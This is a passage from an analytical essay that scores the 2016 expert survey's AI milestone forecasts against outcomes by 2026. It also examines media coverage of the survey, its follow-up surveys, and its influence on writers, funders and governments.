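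The rounding exaggerated the original forecasts' advantage over other dates. With straight lines, the later dates score 0.23 and the sooner ones 0.25, and the original forecasts are still best, but only slightly. The 0.31 came from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. According to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore's post originally gave 0.19, and the score rose to 0.21 when he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves. Counting the history essay as met would have raised it to 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. He considered only public results, which he acknowledged probably made his count of milestones met too low.

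A third check gives better evidence of whether the forecasts were accurate by luck. Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates with what had happened and found that respondents had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only Angry Birds had not been achieved by the date to which respondents gave a 90% chance. Alexander was impressed until he looked at the 2022 repeat of the survey, which asked a similar group the same questions.

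The 2022 respondents gave AI even odds of winning at poker by 2027, though Pluribus had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared a few months after that survey, and by Alexander's count it met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. The tasks they expected soonest correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the tasks AI achieved.

Alexander's explanation is that many people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They wouldn't have moved if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and would have moved six years if respondents had a fixed number of years in mind. The three-year shift is consistent with people partly answering out of habit, in which case the 2016 dates look accurate partly because they happened to fall when language models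 arrived.

### How many milestones respondents expected by 2026

The number of milestones expected within ten years depends heavily on which answers one uses. For people who named years, the median 50% date was within ten years for 28 of the 32 milestones, though for 15 of those it was exactly ten. The aggregate forecast put the 50% date within ten years for 20 milestones. For people who gave probabilities, the median chances at ten years add up to 12.9 milestones.

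The fixed-probabilities answers give an expected total of about 18 milestones, if we interpolate linearly between the dates people named. That is close to the 19 that AI met if the disputed milestones count. The fixed-years answers were close to the total of 14 that excludes them. The 28 and the 20 are not predictions of the total, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

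The table lists all 32, from the most to the least likely according to people who gave probabilities.

| Milestone | Median chance within ten years | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 90% | 2019 | Not met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 2020 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 70% | 2022 | Not met |
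| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 65% | 2024 | Met |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 60% | 2027 | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 2024 | Not met |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 55% | 2022 | Not met |
| Sort images of unseen kinds of object | 50% | 2020 (simple median) | Met |
| Learn to sort long lists | 50% | 2022 | Met |
| Answer factoid questions | 50% | 2023 | Met |
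| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 50% | 2024 | Met |
| Write simple Python programs | 50% | 2024 | Met |
| Beat testers at all Atari games | 50% | 2025 | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 2025 | Not met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 2026 | Met |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | End of 2027 | Met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | 2023 | Not met |
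| Provide phone banking | 40% | 2024 | Not met |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | 2026 | Met |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 30% | 2026 | Not met |
| Explain a machine's moves in games | 30% | 2026 | Disputed |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 30% | 2028 | Met |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 27.5% | 2027 | Disputed |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 25% | 2025 | Disputed |
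| Write a good high-school history essay | 25% | 2026 | Met |
| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes | 25% | 2028 | Not met |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 20% | 2031 | Disputed |
| Translate a new language from one parallel text | 20% | 2033 | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players with human practice | 10% | 2034 | Not met |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 2050 | Met |
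| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 5% | 2059 | Disputed |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 1% | 2049 | Not met |

The best evidence on theorems dates from October 2026, a few months after the ten-year mark in June. It still counts, because the survey's definition requires only that a laboratory could have produced the results within a year of that mark.

### The score at the ten-year mark

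The ten-year probabilities score 0.25 if the disputed milestones count as not met, and 0.33 if they count as met. A forecast of 50% for every milestone would have scored 0.25 either way. If every median had been the right probability, the expected score would have been about 0.20.

The respondents' knowledge of particular tasks added very little. Someone who knew only that AI would reach 14 of the 32 milestones could have given each a 44% chance and also scored 0.25. If the disputed milestones are counted as not met, shuffling the probabilities between tasks gives a worse average score of 0.29, so the forecasts did contain some information. If they are counted as met, the average shuffle scores 0.32, slightly better than the real forecasts. The correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.21 under the first count and −0.07 under the second, so the 2016 group was no better at ranking tasks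 than Alexander found the 2022 group to be.

The forecasts were worst for the tasks respondents were most confident would be feasible. They gave seven milestones more than a 50% chance, and AI clearly reached only two. They gave nine exactly 50%, and AI reached eight. Of the 16 they thought less likely than not, AI reached four, and five are disputed.

Four milestones counted as not met were probably feasible: Angry Birds, StarCraft, phone banking and reading aloud. The table shows the effect of counting them as met. It also compares the two framings. Ten-year probabilities for people who named years come from straight-line interpolation between those years.

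| How the outcomes are counted | Number met | Score, fixed years | Score, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed as not met | 14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Disputed as met | 19 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Disputed as not met, four probably feasible as met | 18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Disputed as met, four probably feasible as met | 23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

We can't tell from the milestones which framing produces better forecasts, because the answer depends on how many milestones count as feasible. The people who named years gave higher probabilities, so the more milestones count, the more accurate their forecasts look. If only public demonstrations count, they were clearly overconfident. They gave nine milestones at least a 90% chance within ten years, and AI has demonstrably reached four of those.

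### Errors by field

The overall total hides errors in opposite directions.

| Field | Expected within ten years | Met | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Language | 3.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Songs and books | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sight and speech | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Robots | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematics, programming and science | 1.3 | 3 | 2 |

Since Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023, mathematics has become the largest source of error. When the disputed milestones count as not met, the Putnam forecast alone accounts for about a ninth of the total penalty, slightly more than the Angry Birds forecast.

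Robotics is a fairer test of the forecasts than games, because labs lost interest in several of the games, while companies still badly want machines that can handle objects.

### Why 32 milestones are not 32 tests

Without large language models, AI might have clearly reached only seven milestones instead of 14. The other seven depended on these models: answering the three kinds of question, translating, writing the essay, writing Python programs and solving the Putnam problems.

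A standard formula shows how much a shared cause like this matters. If n outcomes have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. Nobody has measured r for these milestones, but even a modest 0.1 reduces 32 to about eight.

Correlation between milestones also widens the range of totals that would fit the forecasts. If the milestones were independent, an expected total of 12.9 would have a 95% range of about 8 to 18. With a correlation of 0.1, the range is about 3 to 23. A total of 14 or 19 therefore fits the forecasts, but so do totals that would have suggested a very different pace of AI progress. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues seems to have treated milestones as independent, so its range of 1 to 7 is probably too narrow as well.

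### Does this say anything about the date for HLMI?

The milestone forecasts may be evidence about the longer forecasts because the same people made both. *When will AI exceed human performance?* suggested that the milestones would show how reliable individual experts were. If the experts had been wildly wrong about the next ten years, there would be little reason to believe them about the next 45. Their forecasts of the total number of milestones met were not wildly wrong, and Levermore thought this should slightly increase a sceptic's trust in the longer forecasts. He also warned that he had found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

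Being right about milestones is little reason to trust the same person's date for human-level AI. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 sample, people who expected milestones sooner didn't expect human-level AI sooner. If respondents had based both dates on a single view of how fast AI was progressing, the two should have been correlated.

The three milestones that respondents expected to take longest were succeeding in the Putnam math competition, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestseller. Their aggregate forecasts put each more than 30 years away. AI has reached one, arguably reached another, and made much faster progress toward the third than respondents expected. This suggests that their long-range forecasts were too late, at least for mental work.

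However, after only ten years, we can show that a 34-year forecast was too late, but not that it was too early. Even if the ten-year chances for all three milestones had been correct and independent, there was an 11% chance that AI would reach at least one by now. The Putnam result alone is therefore only moderate evidence that the forecasts were too late. The evidence is stronger if the theorem milestone also counts as reached, although both results come from the same advance.

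Later forecasts support the idea that experts were slow to adjust on mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that researchers still expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but AI solved one in September 2026.

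Experts sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected scores near 90% on a well-known programming test, but the best result was closer to 80%. In the spring of 2026, by contrast, forecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. Their median answers were between three and four hours, but a model had already reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If forecasts for a single year can miss in either direction, a forecast for 2061 should have a very wide margin of error.

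The date for HLMI also depends on the slowest area rather than the average. Faster progress in mathematics brings HLMI closer only if mathematics would otherwise have been among the last obstacles, or if AI that is good at mathematics and programming speeds up research on everything else. The laundry and LEGO milestones suggest that physical work could take longer, but neither forecast is late enough to justify a delay of decades. The milestones therefore give some reason to think that 2061 is too late, but they help very little in choosing another date.

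## How was the survey reported, and what did it influence?

News organisations in many countries reported on the survey within weeks of the preprint's release in May 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets, including Newsweek, the BBC, a Finnish technology magazine and a trade site for translators. Grace writes in *Media* that Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, ranked the paper the 16th most discussed of 2017. The score used for the ranking covered 4,708 tweets, 137 news stories and 24 Facebook posts by 15 November, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017).

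A high rank shows that many people mentioned the paper, not that they read it or changed their minds. An Altmetric score adds up online mentions, weighted by type of source (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2017), so a careless summary of someone else's summary can raise it.

Most reports credited Oxford and Yale, since the paper lists Grace at Oxford as well as at AI Impacts. AI Impacts, the small Berkeley project that ran the survey, got much less notice. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, named the Future of Life Institute as one of the research institutions, though it was only a funder. Catacora (2024), in *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, wrongly attributed the 2023 repeat of the survey to the University of California at Berkeley.

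### Forecasts reported as schedules

Reporters were most interested in dates, especially for when AI would be able to do people's jobs. Nine of the 23 headlines from 2017 on Grace's list are about work, and most of the others give a date or suggest that the article does. According to AI Impacts, many reports also stressed the gap between Asian and North American forecasts. Some also discussed policy, including a Newsweek article on universal basic income and an Indian newspaper's argument that India needed to modernise its jobs.

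Several reports presented a 50% chance that machines could do a job as a prediction that they would be doing it. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), a repost from Business Insider, opens with the advice not to expect a human at the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. The headline of Tung's *AI experts predict the future* (2017) describes truck drivers as "out of jobs" by that year. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) states, without giving a probability, that the experts believed all jobs would be fully automated in the next 120 years.

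The paper's abstract made these mistakes easy. The first version of *When will AI exceed human performance?* states that researchers predict AI will outperform humans "in many activities in the next ten years", then gives six examples with dates but no probabilities. Three of the six (retail work, bestselling books and surgery) have dates between 2031 and 2053. A 50% chance is mentioned only in the next sentence, which is about all tasks and all jobs. A reporter who relied on the abstract could not have known that the 2027 date for truck driving meant a 50% chance by that year.

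The chart of milestones caused another problem because it put answers from three separate sets of questions on one timeline. Lubin's article treated the timeline as a single sequence, in which machines do every task better than people after 45 years and then match AI researchers after 86. On 8 June 2017 Grace published a version with a different colour for each set of questions, and warned that "math research" on the chart was a narrow task while "AI researcher" was a whole job.

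Many reports gave both forecasts, 45 years for all tasks and about 120 for all jobs, without noting that they conflict. TechRepublic listed among its takeaways that AI would exceed people at all jobs within 45 years and automate all jobs within 122. Bloggers were quicker to point out the conflict. On 1 June, Peter (2017) calculated in *Do AI Experts Exist?* that the forecasts implied about 75 years in which machines could do every task more cheaply than people but couldn't take over every occupation. A week later, the main points of a Slate Star Codex post were the contradiction and the wide disagreement among respondents. Its author, Scott Alexander, praised the researchers warmly and disclosed that the lead author was his girlfriend (copy on Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2017).

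Other critics thought the dates were wrong. In reply to New Scientist's report, Elon Musk said AI would outperform people by about 2030 to 2040. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, called it obvious that computers of the current kind would never write good poems, do philosophy or understand mathematics.

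### The 5% figure in 2017 and 2024

In 2017 most reporters who mentioned the median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome treated it as low. AI Impacts records that the Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma considered it relatively good news, and that New Scientist found it less alarming than the likely social effects of AI. Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017) contrasted the fears in films such as *Terminator* with "only a 5% chance". It also claimed that a majority of researchers expected AI to benefit humanity, but the survey paper doesn't report how many did. A few outlets were more worried. Axios emphasised the risks, and TechRepublic said the world should guard against a global catastrophe.

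The median was again 5% in the 2023 survey, and this time that figure was the news. Six of the nine headlines about that survey on Grace's list mention extinction, while none of the 23 from 2017 does. New Scientist reported in its 2017 headline that AI would beat people at everything by 2060, and in its 2024 headline that there is a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. Business Insider also covered both surveys, though its 2024 headline put the word "only" before the 5%.

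The researchers' estimate hadn't risen, so it can't explain the change in the coverage's tone. The most likely reason is ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which made powerful AI easier for editors and readers to imagine. The coverage is therefore poor evidence that the respondents were relaxed in 2017 or had become alarmed by 2024.

### The claim that experts were wrong about Go

Several outlets reported that the experts had not expected AI to win at Go until about 2027, and that DeepMind had proved them wrong almost immediately. The earliest source seems to be an article that MIT Technology Review published at the end of May 2017, days after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), an uncredited copy of that article, dates the forecast to 2015 and states that DeepMind took two years instead of 12.

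Almost every part of this is wrong. The researchers chose people who had published at conferences in 2015, but they ran the survey in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. The question, which AI Impacts has preserved, mentions AlphaGo by name and includes an estimate that it had played a hundred million games against itself. Respondents were forecasting when a machine could win after playing only as many games as a top human plays. No program has publicly done this yet. The aggregate forecast was 17.6 years, or early 2034, not 2027.

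The condition is in the paper's label for the milestone, "Go (same training as human)", and two reporters reported it correctly. Tung explained on 1 June that the forecast assumed equal practice and quoted the numbers of games, but he gave the predicted date as about 2028. Lubin quoted the whole question and the correct forecast of 17.6 years. Tung and MIT Technology Review both seem to have used a forecast of roughly 12 years, counted from different starting points. They may have misread the chart, where Go is close to the 5-kilometre race, which had a forecast of 11.8 years.

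The mistaken version spread anyway. Big Think's *Here's when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus* credits MIT Technology Review and concludes that such predictions "have a way of coming earlier". InsideHook repeated the 2027 date and the claim that the predictions were from 2015, which suggests it relied on the same article. Even AI Impacts' list of coverage summarises a blog post, without correcting it, as describing how AI surpassed people at Go much faster than researchers had predicted.

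The error mattered because the Go forecast was the only one that readers in 2017 thought they could check. It made it seem that the respondents had missed the most famous result in their field. The respondents did turn out to be far too cautious about mathematics, but their Go forecast was not evidence of excessive caution.

### Forty years and retirement

The same MIT Technology Review article gave a reason to treat the 45-year forecast for HLMI with caution. The writer argued that forty years is about the length of a working life, so anything further off will happen after everyone now working has retired and must depend on technology that today's experts have no practical experience with. AI Impacts summarized this differently, as a theory that "40 years" can stand for the end of a respondent's own career, and said it had found no evidence for that theory.

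Similar ideas are older than the survey. In comments on Grace (2022), a post about the 2022 repeat, one reader describes the supposed Maes–Garreau law, according to which people always predict that human-level AI will arrive well after they retire, when a failed forecast can no longer embarrass them at work. According to Platt's law, which Alexander discussed in his 2023 essay, people usually predict it will arrive 30 years ahead.

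If respondents had been naming their own retirement dates, senior researchers would have given earlier ones. For example, someone with 29 working years left would have given a forecast about a quarter shorter than a colleague with 38 years left. The paper's regression can test this because nine years is roughly one standard deviation of seniority among the respondents. Researchers who were more senior by that amount gave forecasts about 10% longer, with a 95% range from 15% shorter to 42% longer. The predicted effect of about 25% shorter is outside that range.

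The 2022 data don't support the theory either. A reader of Grace's post plotted experience against HLMI dates and found that more experienced people gave slightly later dates, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The aggregate date also moved from 2061 to 2059 between the two surveys, but it would have moved to 2067 if respondents had kept placing HLMI 45 years away. Retirement also couldn't explain the 44-year gap between the forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America.

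None of this refutes the article's more modest point, that experts know little about technology that doesn't exist yet. That is a sensible reason to distrust any long forecast, but it applies equally to forecasts of 30 and 45 years.

### The 2019 follow-up

The survey's clearest influence was on other researchers, who reused its questions. The first large follow-up was by Zhang and colleagues, who collected most answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error had removed some questions from the questionnaires sent to part of the sample, so they sent out a corrected version in March 2020.

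The study surveyed two groups. The first was authors from the 2018 conferences, 296 of whom gave usable forecasts. For the second, the team wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. This was apparently the first time anyone had asked the same people for a second forecast of AI progress.

| | 2016 survey | New respondents, 2019 | Matched respondents |
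|---|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Every task |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Date for even odds | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 when asked in 2016, 2076 when asked in 2019 |

All the dates in the table come from the median-parameters method, which is why the first column has 2058 instead of the published 2061.

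Zhang and colleagues describe the 2058 and 2060 results as a sign of stable opinion. But the newer definition is much easier to meet, because it leaves out up to a tenth of tasks, doesn't mention cost and compares machines with a typical worker. If researchers' views of AI had stayed the same, the forecast date should have been earlier. Researchers may have become a little more cautious about general AI, which would fit the 14-year delay in the matched group, although that change wasn't statistically significant. Or they may hardly notice the details of a definition and simply feel that human-level AI is about four decades away, as the forecasts of 42 years in 2016 and 41 in 2019 suggest.

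The matched group wasn't typical of the original sample. People with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied to the second invitation and 29% of those who didn't. People with Asian degrees had given much earlier dates in 2016, so their low share of the matched group may partly explain why its starting date was later than the full sample's.

The follow-up's switch from "feasible" to "achieved and made public" makes milestone forecasts much easier to score, because nobody has to guess what a laboratory could have done. But respondents then have to predict what laboratories will choose to work on as well as what they can do. A forecaster who correctly thought that a program could learn StarCraft from video would still be marked wrong if no laboratory tried it.

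Even with this stricter wording, researchers' forecast dates became earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that the two surveys shared. Angry Birds was one of the exceptions, moving from mid-2020 to late 2022. Their forecast date for human-level AI did not change.

The question about the long-run effects of human-level AI was answered by 373 people from both groups. Their average score was 0.59, slightly more optimistic than the 0.52 in 2016, but a change that small could easily be chance. Their median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the surveys before and after, so it looks more like an exception than the start of a trend.

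Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) extended the project to governance in a companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared the 524 people who had answered any part of the new survey with the 2016 respondents and with the American public, and found that researchers placed high trust in international organisations to manage AI. The follow-up's funders included Open Philanthropy, an OECD fellowship programme and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Department of Defense programme that funds social science.

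### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with nearly the same questions and about 740 respondents. The aggregate forecast for HLMI was 2059, and 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, compared with just under half in 2016. Among 2016 respondents who answered again, the share was 59%, so part of the rise may have come from new people entering the field.

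The 2023 repeat drew 2,778 respondents from a wider range of conferences and journals, and moved the forecast dates to 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Nonresponse remained a concern despite the larger sample. Only 15% of those invited responded, and participants in an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* disagreed about how much that mattered.

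### Books, philanthropy and governments

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, cites several of the survey's numbers in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He uses the 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and the 10% chance by 2025 as evidence that experts find such machines plausible, but warns against reading them as a measure of when the machines will arrive. He also finds it remarkable that a typical researcher would see a 5% chance, the median answer, of the field's ultimate goal turning out extremely badly for humanity.

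The 50% figure also helped shape one of the book's best-known estimates, Ord's one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next hundred years. In explaining it, he starts from the expert community's roughly even odds that machines will outperform people at almost every task within a century. That puts even odds later than the survey's forecast for HLMI but earlier than its forecast for full automation. The rest of the estimate, about whether people would keep control of such machines, is Ord's own judgement.

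Open Philanthropy also cited the survey, but it had decided to work on AI before seeing any results. On 6 May 2016, three days after the survey opened, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years.

In 2021 Karnofsky listed the survey among several lines of evidence about when transformative AI would arrive, and read it as giving about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. He noted that the questions about jobs had produced much later dates. His own estimate was also about 50% by 2060, but he relied heavily on research into how much computing power transformative AI would need, so the match doesn't show that the survey changed his mind.

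Ord and Open Philanthropy, which both used the survey's numbers, were also close to the project. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as did three of the paper's five authors, and Open Philanthropy had helped fund the research. Their use of the numbers is therefore weaker evidence of influence than use by outsiders would be.

Governments seem to have used the 2016 survey very little. Grace's selected list of coverage and citations includes one parliamentary document, a 2021 background study for the European Parliament by the political scientist Ulrike Franke on AI governance as a tool of EU foreign policy. The citation shows that Franke found the survey relevant, but not that it changed any votes in the parliament.

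The 2022 repeat played a larger part in public debate. Grace's list for that survey includes an open letter calling for an AI treaty and the British government's discussion paper on the risks of the most advanced AI, published in October 2023 before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, used recent expert surveys to tell general readers that 90% of experts thought human-level AI plausible within a century. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors opened a *New York Times* essay by asking whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash. They wrote that more than 700 researchers had answered the survey and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, but only about 150 people had received the question that produced that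 result.

The 2016 survey contributed indirectly to these later uses by supplying most of the questions and a baseline for comparison. Any effect of the numbers on a government's decisions is much harder to establish. By the time of the Bletchley summit, ministers had seen ChatGPT, and the heads of the leading laboratories had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the British government had strong reasons to act even without a survey.
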